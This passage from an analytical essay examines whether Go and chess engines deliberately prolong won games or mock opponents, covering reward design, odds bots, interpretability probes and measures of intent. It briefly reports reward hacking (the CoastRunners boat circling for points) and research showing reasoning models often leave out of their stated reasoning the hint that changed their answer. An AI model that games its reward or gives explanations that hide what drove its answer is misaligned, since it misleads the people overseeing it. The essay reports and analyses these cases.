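KataGo also plays its training games to the end instead of resigning, which could have given it more practice at finishing than AlphaGo Zero had. Any extra practice was limited, because once the losing side has almost no chance left, KataGo keeps only about a tenth of the positions for training. AlphaGo Zero got a similar share by playing out a tenth of its games.

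Wu confirmed in a later forum thread, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, that KataGo still combined the two rewards. Another thread, *Board evaluations unbiased by komi* (2022), lists settings for a "static" and a "dynamic" reward for points. The names suggest that one part stays fixed while the other follows the expected score.

The reward doesn't seem to have made KataGo's endgame exact. In Husna and Müller's tests, KataGo sometimes missed the theoretically strongest moves and played weaker ones that still preserved the best result. If those weaker moves would have led to the same final score, KataGo lost no reward by playing them. The tests therefore don't show that KataGo still gives up points.

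### When only the score counts

*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that played only for points on a 9×9 board. It was a version of Leela Zero trained to predict the final score instead of the winner, and its search looked for the highest expected score.

The program learned to play, but it stopped improving early. After a similar number of training games, it was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than SAI. By the usual Elo formula, it would beat SAI less than once in 5,000 games.

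The program also lost 14 of its 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur who co-wrote the study, although it was clearly ahead in several of them. In balanced positions, it repeatedly attacked to increase its score when it could have settled for a narrow win, and it lost when those attacks failed. It also seemed unable to sacrifice a few stones for a better result elsewhere.

A program that maximises its average score can choose a move that usually loses. Suppose one move always wins by half a point, while another wins by 30 points a fifth of the time and loses by 5 points otherwise. The second move averages 2 points, so the program chooses it and loses four games out of five. A program that maximises its chance of winning would choose the first move.

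This was a single training run, and Pasqualini and colleagues changed the goal only partly. They trained each network to predict the score, but a new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of its games against the old one. A network that scored heavily in its wins but lost slightly more often would have been rejected. This mismatch may have slowed the program's progress, so the study doesn't show that training on score must fail. It does suggest why programmers have kept winning as the main objective and added points as a smaller reward or an imagined handicap.

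### Teaching Leela how long a win will take

Chess engines waste moves rather than points, so they need a different correction. Su's bonus for shorter wins in Leela Chess Zero would have worked only once the search had reached the end of the game. In May 2020, the developers took a step towards solving this problem by adding a network output called the "moves left head", which predicts how many moves remain in the game (Lc0, 2020, release notes for version 0.25).

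With this prediction, an engine can compare the lengths of two wins before it has found mate in either. If two moves both have a winrate of 0.99, but the network predicts that the game will last 8 more moves after one and 45 after the other, the search can favour the first.

Version 0.25 made this possible, but the developers were only starting to train networks with the new output. They listed shorter wins as a possible use, "hopefully reducing 'shuffling'". They also hoped to use the prediction in training games, so that the network would learn to avoid shuffling even when the search didn't use the prediction. This would address the cause more directly, because later networks would be trained on fewer examples of shuffling.

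If Leela usually takes 30 moves to win a position that it could win in 5, a network trained on Leela's own games will learn to predict 30. The prediction can still help as long as it is lower for positions closer to the end, and it should improve as Leela's games get shorter.

In *Lc0 Game Length* (2021), computer chess forum member Brian Richardson wrote that the moves-left prediction didn't appear to make Leela stronger, but that it tended to reduce the "trolling" Leela was known for in endgames. This is one user's impression, without any counts. The prediction may not explain all of the reduction, because Leela also changed in other ways between 2018 and 2021, and the worst of the trolling in 2018 probably came from the faulty tablebase lookup.

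If Richardson was right, Leela had mostly been wasting moves in positions it would have won anyway. If those moves had been spoiling many wins, Leela should have become stronger when it stopped making them. A direct test would be to play the same network from the same won positions with the prediction switched on and off, then compare the number of moves and the number of wins.

KataGo's developers changed the tie-break for another reason. According to their documentation, when several moves have equal value, the search tends to favour the one the policy network rated most likely, and to favour it more strongly than the network did. A small preference can therefore grow over many rounds of training.

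To counter this, KataGo makes the policy network's probabilities slightly more even before each training search. If one move has a probability of 0.70 and another 0.20, the first is 3.5 times as likely. With the setting KataGo uses late in the game, the ratio falls to about 3.1. The developers did this to make the program explore more moves, and it doesn't favour larger or quicker wins. But it should stop an arbitrary habit, including one that looks like teasing, from becoming steadily stronger.

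### How strong a preference could these changes hide?

These changes only made the programs' objectives favor points or a quick finish, without addressing mockery of the opponent. SAI then gained points in the games it won, using the same networks as before. Since those networks could already avoid the waste, this is strong evidence that the old objective allowed it.

This result doesn't quite rule out a preference for narrow wins, because a program with a slight preference might give it up for a large enough reward. But the size of the reward limits how strong the preference can have been. If a reward of 0.013 per point were enough to stop a program from wasting points, any preference for wasting them would have to be worth less than 0.013 per point.

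SAI's averaging sets a much looser limit. In the worked example, it increased the difference made by a 4-point loss from 0.0024 to 0.30, which would outweigh a fairly strong preference. KataGo's reward is smaller and could set a tighter limit, but someone would need to count its slack moves with and without the reward.

A better experiment would keep shrinking the reward while giving the program more time to search. If the program is indifferent to wasting points, even a tiny reward should eventually stop the slack moves, although a reward ten times smaller would need about a hundred times as many search passes. If the program preferred to waste points and valued each wasted point at 0.01, the slack moves would return once the reward fell below 0.01, and more searching would not remove them. The tester would have to use positions where the value network's errors are smaller than the reward,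 such as simple endings with a known best score, because a persistent error could look like a preference.

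## Programs built to tease, entertain or exploit an opponent

Programmers have sometimes deliberately built engines that waste points or moves, which the engines in the previous sections were not designed to do. The best-known example is Mittens, a chess bot presented as a cartoon kitten.

### The kitten that taunted its opponents

Chess.com released Mittens on 1 January 2023 along with four other cat-themed bots, which had ratings between 800 and 1400. The announcement, *Cat Bots*, gave Mittens's strength as a question mark, and the site then listed its rating as 1. But according to Chess.com's later account, *Mittens*, the bot was as good as the chess engine Komodo at full strength. People played it almost 40 million times that month, and it won more than 99% of its games.

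Will Whalen, who worked for Chess.com, had the idea for Mittens, a very strong bot with cute eyes. He told CNN that its listed rating of 1 would surprise opponents and give it a psychological advantage. Sean Becker led the team that wrote its personality, including taunts such as "I am become Mittens, the destroyer of kings."

Becker told The Wall Street Journal he thought it would be "way more demoralizing and funny" if Mittens slowly ground its opponents down instead of simply smashing them. The model for this style was Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion known for patient positional play.

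This comes very close to toying, since the team chose a slower way of winning because it was more humiliating. But the preference was the team's, and the engine could carry it out without any representation of humiliation.

Chess.com did not disclose how Mittens worked. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who had helped to develop Komodo, offered a guess on a computer chess forum, in *'Mittens ChessBot' (Chess.com) Stuns Chessworld* (2023). He wrote that he had no inside information, but that the simplest method would be to take Komodo at full strength and change some of its parameters, which he presumed would weaken it slightly.

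A small change to an engine's scoring could be enough to make it pass up exchanges. Suppose an engine scores an exchange of pieces at +3.0 and a quiet move at +2.9. If a programmer subtracts 0.2 from every exchange, the engine plays the quiet move and more pieces stay on the board. It would do this against any opponent, including another engine, which could not be demoralised.

Becker described Mittens's style over a whole game, and nobody seems to have published counts of what it did once it was certain to win. Its best-known long game, 166 moves against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, ended in a draw, so it isn't an example of Mittens delaying a win. Nakamura noticed that Mittens sometimes missed the best move, as we would expect from a slightly weakened engine.

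The taunts probably did more than the moves to make Mittens seem cruel. On the forum where Kaufman posted, one member couldn't see how it differed from hundreds of other engines weaker than Stockfish. Another replied that the big deal was basically that it talked trash while it beat you. Becker's team wrote the taunts, so they aren't evidence of why the engine chose its moves.

### Go programs that hold back

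A strong program can also keep the game close as a courtesy to a weak opponent. In Go, the weaker player traditionally receives handicap stones, but these can make the game less enjoyable, and even nine are not enough for an intermediate player to beat the best programs. Ikeda and Viennot's *Production of Various Strategies and Position Control for Monte-Carlo Go* (2013) proposed methods for entertaining human players by adjusting the program's moves. Shi's *Position Control and Production of Strategies for Deep Learning Go Programs* describes the aim of position control as making strong programs play close games against weak players.

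Shi, Fan and colleagues argue that an entertaining program should deliberately choose gentle or weak moves that still look natural. The requirement to look natural separates this from mockery. The table below gives invented numbers for a program that is well ahead and wants to lower its winrate to about 0.60, with the policy network's probability as a rough measure of how natural a move looks.

| Move | Winrate afterwards | Policy probability |
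|---|---|---|
| Strongest move | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Solid defensive move | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Small endgame move | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Filling in its own territory | 0.60 | 0.001 |

A program that chose moves only by winrate would fill in its own territory, and its opponent would probably notice and feel insulted. If the program ignored every move with a probability below 0.05, it would instead play a small endgame move that a human might well have chosen.

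Shi and colleagues report that Ikeda and Viennot's methods worked in Nomitan, a traditional MCTS program, but they found problems when they applied the methods to newer programs. One likely difficulty is that a search guided by a strong policy network spends very little time on weak moves. In the first section's worked example, the blunder received only 2 of the 100 passes. A program that has searched its weaker moves so little may choose one that loses the game when it is supposed to give back only a few points.

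Ikeda and Viennot also worked on giving programs different strategies. Shi and colleagues mention some human players' preference for territory in the centre of the board. Programmers can therefore build in a preference unrelated to winning, so toying is at least technically possible.

A program that holds back should also differ from an indifferent one in its own estimates. Under the winrate formula from the section on Go, with β at 1, a program that is 10 points ahead and targets a winrate of 0.60 has to cut its lead to about 0.4 points. An indifferent program would stop wasting points well before its lead got that small.

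Position control would therefore pass two of the first section's tests for a preference. The program accepts a lower winrate to get a longer contest, and it gives back more points to a weaker opponent because that opponent loses more. Yet it is meant as a kindness. A tester who saw only the moves could conclude that the program was holding back deliberately, but would need to know its objective to tell whether the purpose was kind or cruel.

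### Engines that expect a human to go wrong

In a game at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. An ordinary engine is badly suited to this because its search assumes that the opponent will reply about as well as it would itself. With a knight missing, it therefore rates every move as losing, and its estimated winrate barely changes from one move to another. AlphaGo was in a similar situation when it played strangely in its fourth game against Lee Sedol.

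Leela's developers first dealt with this through a setting called contempt, which specifies how much stronger the engine is than its opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes how this rating difference is used to adjust Leela's predicted chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The developers suggested a difference of 250 points for games at knight odds. The usual Elo formula gives a player with that advantage an expected score of about 81% from an equal position. A later post, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, lists a contempt of 450 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 93%.

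Contempt doesn't change the policy network, so Leela Chess Zero's developers recommended searching at least 10,000 positions to get the intended result. They also warn that the search still finds tactical combinations beyond a player of the strength the user has specified, so the engine may reject a trap because of a refutation its human opponent would never see.

The same post recommends combining strong contempt with a high "moves left threshold", the evaluation above which Leela starts to prefer shorter wins. The bot on Lichess used 0.95. The odds bot therefore plays for complications while the result is in doubt but has a reason to finish quickly once it is nearly certain to win, whereas toying would mean prolonging the game at that point.

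The developers next trained networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how Leela, using contempt, played at knight odds against an engine that emulated strong human play, and how the developers fine-tuned the network on these games. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself, this network could learn which positions a fallible opponent tends to misplay.

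This can make a worse move the right choice. In the invented example below, Leela is a knight down and can either trade queens or retreat a piece to avoid the trade.

| Move | Winrate after the best reply | Winrate after any other reply | Chance that a human finds the best reply | Winrate against a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade queens | 0.05 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.10 |
| Retreat | 0.02 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.21 |

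Against a perfect opponent, trading queens is better than retreating (0.05 versus 0.02), but the retreat more than doubles Leela's chances against this human. AlphaGo's hopeless threats against Lee may have come from a similar average, but an odds network learns its estimates from games against a more suitable opponent.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives examples from real games. Leela avoids exchanges even when this objectively worsens its position, in one case by retreating a knight. It also chooses unusual pawn structures that humans have little experience with.

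The trained networks did much better than contempt alone, according to a project member in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Marcogio9 reports that one of them won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 of 18 unofficial games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. McShane's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that LeelaKnightOdds beat Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in online blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) adds that the dedicated network needs to search fewer positions to find reasonable moves and plays better when several pieces are missing.

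In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes offering $300 in 2026 to the first strong titled player who could win a 30-game series against a version of Leela that gives up its queen for a knight. At the fastest time controls, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize by 20 points to 14.

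Leela's performance was more than 100 Elo points higher at the faster time controls. We would expect this if its performance depended on human mistakes, since people make more mistakes when they have less time. But most of the slower games came later, after the players had gained experience against the bot, so the extra time explains only part of the difference.

In these games, Leela often aimed for closed positions where its opponent couldn't easily make progress, and players needed more than 70 moves on average to defeat it. This could look like stalling, but Kaufman says that Leela would generally allow a draw by repetition if it was still far behind. An engine playing to make its opponent suffer would have kept going instead of taking half a point from a position it evaluated as losing.

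Exploiting an opponent also makes an engine easier to exploit. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but one who always picks paper to beat a habitual rock player will lose to anyone who switches to scissors.

In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a player called ArnieChipmunk describes doing roughly this to LeelaKnightOdds. He noticed that the bot would enter sharp, well-studied openings, where its missing knight mattered most, so he prepared an old gambit. He lost with it several times before he won. Even then, he needed dozens of moves to convert a rook ending with three extra passed pawns.

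Leela plays objectively worse moves against humans, and only against humans, because it wins more games that way. This may look like toying, but the moves would count as toying only if they lowered Leela's chances against the opponent it was actually facing, or left those chances unchanged while making the win slower or more humiliating.

### When the reward pays for delay

A programmer can also accidentally make an engine prolong won games. Suppose an engine gets 1 point for a win and 0.1 for each capture. If it can checkmate at once, it gets 1 point for doing so but 1.5 for taking five more pieces first, so it takes the pieces.

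A spectator would see the engine capture all of a beaten opponent's remaining pieces before giving checkmate. The engine delays mate only because captures add to its score, so it should mate at once when its opponent has only a king left, whereas an engine designed to prolong the game would keep playing.

A mild discount would not solve the problem. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and one capture per move, the slow route is still worth 1.44. Delaying mate by one move to make a capture increases the total reward whenever 0.1 + γ is greater than 1. The programmer would need a γ below 0.9 to make the engine finish, and a win 20 moves away would then be worth only about 0.12.

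The engine would also take large risks to capture pieces. If it gets no reward for a spoiled win but keeps its reward for captures, it would accept almost a 50% chance of spoiling the win to collect the extra 0.5. The Go program that Pasqualini and colleagues trained to maximise its score had a similar weakness.

Unlike captures, which eventually run out, some rewards can be collected indefinitely. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but did not directly reward progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there hitting them repeatedly instead of finishing the race. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored about 20% more on average than human players.

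This is a clear case of a trained agent that put off finishing because delaying raised its score. It wasn't toying with the other boats, since it would have scored just as well without them. It also hadn't secured a win before it began delaying.

An engine would need a different reward to make it toy with opponents. A programmer could reward it with 0.01 for every move it makes while its winrate is above 0.99. An engine maximising this reward would put off mate even against a lone king, and would finish only when the fifty-move rule put the win at risk. The programmer could also reward humiliation by adding a bonus for winning with an underpromoted piece. Both rules would be easy to write, but none of the engines in the previous sections had anything like them.

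### Language models that can explain themselves

Unlike Leela and AlphaGo, a language model can write a taunt or give a reason along with its move. Its training text contains plenty of human trash talk, so it could easily play a gloating villain if asked. But the tournaments and papers of 2025 and 2026 seem to include no documented case of a language model delaying a certain win to mock its opponent or enjoy the game for longer.

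To toy with an opponent, the model would have to recognise that it was winning, find a quick finish and keep the win safe while it delayed. Many models would struggle with that. Gemini, for example, failed to win most of its games from winning positions in the xiangqi study. If a model this unreliable doesn't play a quick mate, it most likely failed to find it.

A stronger model might be able to choose between a quick win and a slow one, and might explain why it chose the slow one, but a model's stated reasons don't reliably show what caused its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

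The questions had fixed answers, so the percentages may not carry over to games or to newer models. But a model's explanation of its moves in a game can also be unreliable, whether or not it admits to toying with its opponent. A model that writes that it wanted to savour the win may have missed the mate and then produced a remark typical of a boastful player. If it writes that it chose the safer route, it may have had another reason, or none that it could report.

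The models in Chen and colleagues' experiments wrote their reasoning before they answered, but they usually left out the hint that had changed their answer. A model's stated reason for a move may therefore be incomplete even if the model wrote it before the move and could use it to choose.

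## How engine play is examined, and what would show intent

A language model can explain its move, though perhaps unreliably, but Leela and KataGo produce only the move, some numbers from the search and the activity inside a neural network. Analysts have several ways to study these, most of which are better at detecting a slack move than at explaining it.

### Comparing moves with a better player

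In a chess position with few enough pieces, a tablebase can distinguish a move that only delays the win from one that gives up the win, but it can't show why the engine chose the move.

When a position has too many pieces for a tablebase, the analyst can use a stronger engine. The usual measure of error is the gap between that engine's score for its top move and its score for the move under study. Chess engines give these scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

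Centipawns are misleading when one side is far ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, convert Stockfish's scores to winning chances with a standard formula:

winning chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 · centipawns))

A move that cuts a lead from 20 pawns to 15 loses 500 centipawns, but by this formula the winning chance only falls from 99.9% to 99.6%. From a level position, the same loss would reduce it from 50% to 14%. An engine that isn't built to maximize its lead can therefore have a very high average error in won games while barely reducing its chance of winning. Analysts should judge slack moves by the loss in winning chance.

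### People also make bigger errors when they are ahead

Human players, too, get less accurate when they are winning. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess errors, measured this in several thousand games by players rated near 2200. Their average error was about 0.1 pawns per move in level positions (Regan 2024, *Daniel Kahneman, 1934–2024*). It doubled to 0.2 when the player to move was 1.1 pawns ahead and tripled to 0.3 when the player was 1.1 pawns behind. Regan found a similar pattern among amateurs rated near 1400 and grandmasters rated near 2600.

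Regan's explanation is that people judge a difference relative to what is already at stake. Someone might drive across town to save $10 on a $20 radio but not on a $1,000 television. A rival explanation is that players rationally take more risks when the game is unbalanced, because an error then lowers their expected score by less.

*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) gives a curve that relates a player's advantage in pawns to expected score. On this curve, an error of 0.1 pawns in a level position lowers expected score by about 1.9 percentage points. For a player 1.1 pawns ahead, an error of 0.12 pawns would lower it by the same amount. The players rated near 2200 averaged 0.2 pawns, so the flatter curve seems to explain only a small part of the increase. The comparison is rough because the two analyses used different players and versions of Stockfish.

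Regan and his co-authors also looked at games between players at least 150 rating points apart. That gap is worth about a pawn on Stockfish's scale, so if players were taking rational risks, the evaluation at which they made the smallest errors should have shifted by about a pawn. It stayed at zero whether the opponent was stronger or weaker, which supports the psychological explanation.

Neither explanation involves a wish to mock the opponent. An engine whose errors grow with its lead is therefore not behaving strangely by human standards, and this pattern alone is weak evidence of toying.

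Regan and colleagues found that in games between engines, the error curve was nearly flat when the engine was ahead. But they published in 2014, before AlphaGo, when the leading chess engines gave a position a higher score when the lead was bigger. We would expect such engines to keep playing accurately when accuracy is measured by the same kind of score. A much steeper curve for Leela would support the idea that slack moves come from the objective.

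Leela may be hard to measure this way. When a reader asked for similar figures for engines, Regan replied that noise would dominate his method above a rating of about 3100. The engines in a 2013 championship already measured 3083 by the same method. A tablebase would be a safer standard for today's engines, at least in endings.

Long engine games were also common before AlphaZero. Regan and colleagues compared 84 games played between engines in 2007 and 2008 with 129 games in which people consulted engines but chose the moves themselves. The engines made about 30 moves per game after move 60, counting both sides, while the people with engines made fewer than 6. Human games are therefore a poor guide to how long an engine's games should last.

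### Did the search find the quick win?

An engine can't deliberately pass over a mate it hasn't found. The visit counts and average values from its search help show whether it found one. If the mating move has many visits and a value near 1, the engine probably found the mate and played something else. If the move has very few visits, the engine may have overlooked it.

*Chess AI* (2021) describes an extreme example of a narrow search, in which Leela searched 60 million positions in a puzzle without finding a forced mate. One capture accounted for 92.5% of those positions, though the policy network had given it a probability of only 15.8%.

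*Impartial Games* (2022) reports another position in which Leela failed to recognise a forced mate in five moves. It notes that a conventional engine using alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly. Someone using Stockfish to follow one of Leela's games could therefore see a mate that Leela had missed and think Leela was refusing to play it.

If the engine did find the quick win, the analyst can plot the winrate lost on each slack move against the points or moves it wasted. Unlike indifference or playing for safety, a preference for delay should appear as repeated small losses of winrate in exchange for longer games. This pattern is hard to detect because errors of a few thousandths in the value network could hide it or produce a similar one.

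### Replaying one position

Replaying the position where an engine made an odd move gives an analyst a larger sample only if the engine's choices vary. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested Leela in a deterministic setup, where replaying a position 100 times would produce the same move each time and still give only one observation. The Hex agent's choices did vary between runs, but its 100 continuations still described only one position.

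The same study used a method that could produce more useful variations. It generated 200,000 chess positions without pawns or castling, then rotated and reflected the board. This doesn't change the game, because pawns are the only pieces whose moves depend on direction. The study compared Leela's evaluations of the versions, but an analyst could compare the engine's moves instead.

Each position has eight versions, including the original. If Leela plays the quick win in some and the slow win in others, its choice probably depends on an arbitrary quirk of the network. If it plays the slow win in all eight, the cause is more systematic, though it could still be a bias in the policy network.

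Changing the tie-break tests this more directly. The analyst can make the policy network's probabilities equal for all the winning moves and run the search again. If the slow moves disappear, the policy network caused them. If they remain, the cause is more likely in the value network or the search, but this result doesn't show whether it is an error or a preference.

### Reading the network's activity

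Researchers can also look inside the network to see what it calculates before it chooses a move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this with Leela's policy network, run without search, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker network didn't.

Researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity, on Leela's network. The probe predicted the player's move two turns ahead, after the opponent's reply, and was right 92% of the time. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random settings was right only 15% of the time, so the information came from what Leela's network had learned.

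A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Jenner and colleagues also replaced the network's activity on the square where the player's later move would land with activity from a slightly altered position. In one layer, the average effect was enough to reduce the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square in each puzzle would, on average, have reduced it only to about 37%. The network was therefore using information about the later move to choose the first one.

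This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025) extends their work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and finds that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

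In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, often because the player had sacrificed a piece there. Jenner and colleagues found stronger signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. A sacrifice that looks like showing off can therefore be part of an ordinary calculation of what follows the capture.

An engine would need to be able to plan ahead in order to toy with an opponent, but planning doesn't show that it wants to humiliate them. Training rewards planning because it helps an engine win, whether or not the engine has any other goal.

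Leela's network looks more suspicious in the puzzles where it found the right move in a middle layer and then dropped it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and found that the network was still calculating the winning line. The probe read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In 63.4% of the failures, the correct move was still the network's first choice just before its last processing step.

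So a network can represent a checkmate internally and still play another move. The likely cause is the tendency to play safe described earlier. Finding the quick win inside the network therefore isn't enough to show that the engine deliberately refused it.

Sandmann and colleagues' steering experiment could be adapted to test for a preference for delay. They found directions in the network's activity that raised or lowered the weight it gave to features such as king safety, then shifted the activity along them. At the best setting, the network solved 519 more puzzles out of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions had much less effect.

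An analyst could look for a direction in Leela's activations that makes it choose longer wins, then suppress that direction. If the slow wins disappeared, and suppressing a general tendency toward quiet play didn't have the same effect, this would be evidence that the length of the game itself affected Leela's choices. We would still need to decide whether to call that an intention.

### Goals as a way to predict moves

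In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to explain when it makes sense to say that a machine has goals. He described three ways to predict the computer's next move. With the physical stance, you trace the electricity through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. With the design stance, you follow the instructions in its program. With the intentional stance, you assume that the computer has certain goals and information, and work out the most reasonable move.

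Dennett thinks the intentional stance is justified whenever it predicts well. He doesn't claim that a computer really has beliefs and desires, and thinks that whether it does makes no difference to the prediction. On this view, we can say that Leela wants to win, because this helps us predict that it will avoid losing moves.

But in a won position, assuming that Leela wants to win may be little help in predicting its move. Dennett notes that this method can fail when the goals don't pick out one best move. If thirty moves win, the assumption gives no reason to expect one rather than another. The design stance works better here, because someone who knows the policy network's probabilities and how the search works can often predict the move.

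Dennett's account also helps explain why spectators see mockery. He observes that when someone behaves unexpectedly, we first revise what we think they know or want, and only later question their rationality. A spectator who thinks Leela is too strong to miss a mate may therefore conclude that it wanted something else. That conclusion would be justified only if assuming the extra goal predicted Leela's later moves better than the design stance does.

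MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a numerical score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They build a model that pursues a given goal with some level of skill but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The score is how much better this model predicts the behaviour than a model that picks every action with equal probability. In their example, a mouse can go left or right to find cheese. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

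We can apply this to an engine with ten winning moves, seven of them slow. Suppose it plays a slow one 95% of the time. Its score for the goal of delaying the win is

0.95 · ln(0.95 / 0.70) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / 0.30) = 0.20

An engine that always played a slow move would score 0.36. But this measure compares the engine with a player that chooses at random, and Leela's policy network doesn't choose at random. If the network alone would produce slow moves 90% of the time, replacing 0.70 and 0.30 with 0.90 and 0.10 gives a score of 0.017, so most of the apparent goal would come from the choice of comparison.

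The measure also doesn't distinguish between pursuing a goal and avoiding it. An engine that always finished quickly would score 1.20 for the goal of delay, because it would avoid delay so consistently. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal that its actions can't affect. An engine playing a copy of itself would therefore score 0 for humiliating its opponent, assuming the copy can't be humiliated.

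*Agents and Devices* (2018) compares describing a system as an agent with goals to describing it as a device, and points out that which description fits better depends partly on what the observer already knows. A description of Leela as a device would include its policy network and its rule of playing the most visited move. A spectator who doesn't know about these has more reason to see a goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a network's internal states. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "goal". But once an analyst has written down two models of an engine's play, one with a preference for delaying the win and one without, anyone can check which better predicts the next hundred moves.

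### Would the engine change its move?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to produce the outcome. For example, suppose Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

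Suppose an engine is indifferent to the length of the game and plays a slow winning move instead of a blunder. The blunder would be just as good for the engine if it were also guaranteed to win, so the engine intends to win. Now suppose the alternative is a quick mate. The mate is already as good as the slow move, without any guarantee about the game's length. The definition counts only outcomes that are needed to make the alternative as good, so the engine doesn't intend the delay.

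To intend the delay, the engine would have to rate the quick mate below the slow win, but rate the two equally if the mate came with an equally long game. It would also have to know about the mate, because intention in this sense depends on what the agent believes.

The definition also separates intended outcomes from side effects. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. An opponent's embarrassment could likewise be a side effect of an engine's move.

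Steps towards a goal count as intended. A robot that needs coffee beans to make coffee intends to get the beans. If Leela's developers are right about the tablebase lookup, Leela intended its queen sacrifices against Chiron in this sense, as a way to reach a guaranteed win. We can therefore call the sacrifices deliberate without calling them mockery.

Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of one trained agent, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for going there. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route.

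Guaranteeing a chess engine a long game is harder, but an analyst could try it with a version of Leela that predicts how many moves are left. The analyst would set this prediction to the same number for every move, so that no move seemed to prolong the game. If Leela had been using the prediction to prolong games, it should then play slow moves less often. But a preference for longer games could also affect other parts of the network, so finding no change wouldn't rule it out.

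This behavioural test is unreliable when moves are equally good. Ward and colleagues prove that it agrees with their definition of intent if the agent always chooses the best policy and switches only when the new one is strictly better. But an engine can switch between equally good moves because of a tiny change in its calculations, and the test would wrongly count this as intent.

An engine may switch moves after any change to its search, even one unrelated to the predicted length of the game. To test whether length matters, the analyst can add a placebo, such as a small random change to the search that doesn't affect the predicted length. If the engine switches moves in 20 of 100 positions after the placebo and in 22 after the analyst holds the predicted length constant, there is no reason to think that length mattered.

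Ward and colleagues found a different kind of false result with the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 translated a French text on how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably drew attention to the danger, but a naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. A change meant to secure one outcome can also affect an agent's behaviour in other ways.

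### Counting slow moves

An engine shows a preference for delay only if it plays more slow moves than it would by choosing at random among equally rated moves. Suppose 70% of the equally rated moves are slow in each of 100 independent positions. Random choice would produce about 70 slow moves, with a standard deviation (the typical variation in that number) of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6.

Such an engine would play between 61 and 79 slow moves about 95% of the time, so 75 would give us no reason to suspect a preference. But 95 slow moves would be 5.5 standard deviations above the average. That would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries, so we would need another explanation.

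The positions have to be independent because a single cause can affect many moves in the same game. Suppose the 100 positions came from only ten games, and the engine's ten choices in each game were always all slow or all quick. The standard deviation would rise to 14.5, and 95 slow moves would be only 1.7 standard deviations above the average. Regan and colleagues are similarly cautious and treat all the moves in a game as correlated. Taking only one position from each game is safest.

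The analyst can then correct for the policy network's bias toward certain moves by repeating the search with the value of every winning move fixed at 1, so that the policy network breaks all the ties. If the engine plays 93 slow moves in this control run, that bias explains nearly all of the original 95.

However, this correction can hide a real preference for delay. If something in training had rewarded delay, the policy network would have learned to propose slow moves, and they would appear in the control run too. The analyst therefore needs to find out whether the network proposes these moves because they are slow or because of some other feature they tend to share.

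One such feature is quietness, since quick wins usually involve checks and captures. To separate quietness from slowness, the analyst could choose positions with equal numbers of four kinds of winning move (quick and quiet, quick and forcing, slow and quiet, slow and forcing). The table shows invented results for 100 positions.

| Winning move | Random choice | Habit of quiet moves | Preference for delay |
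|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check or capture | 25 | 10 | 5 |
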